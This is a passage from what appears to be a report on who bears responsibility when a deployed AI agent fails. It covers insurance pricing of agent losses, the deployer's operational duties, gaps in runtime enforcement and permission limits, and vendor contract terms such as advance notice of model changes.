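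This division has no legal force, and its source describes the findings as exploratory. According to the same source, methods for pricing agent failures are still immature, so the shop can't yet expect an insurer to price the $10 million loss reliably. Surapani and colleagues likewise assign operational responsibility to the deployer, which chooses the tools and issues the credentials. They reviewed 89 sources and identified two main gaps, in enforcing rules while the agent runs and in limiting what it can do when it combines permissions that are harmless separately.

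The contract with the vendor should therefore cover whatever the shop can't check. The most important term is advance notice of a new model. If the vendor replaces the model without warning, the shop will be running an agent it hasn't tested.
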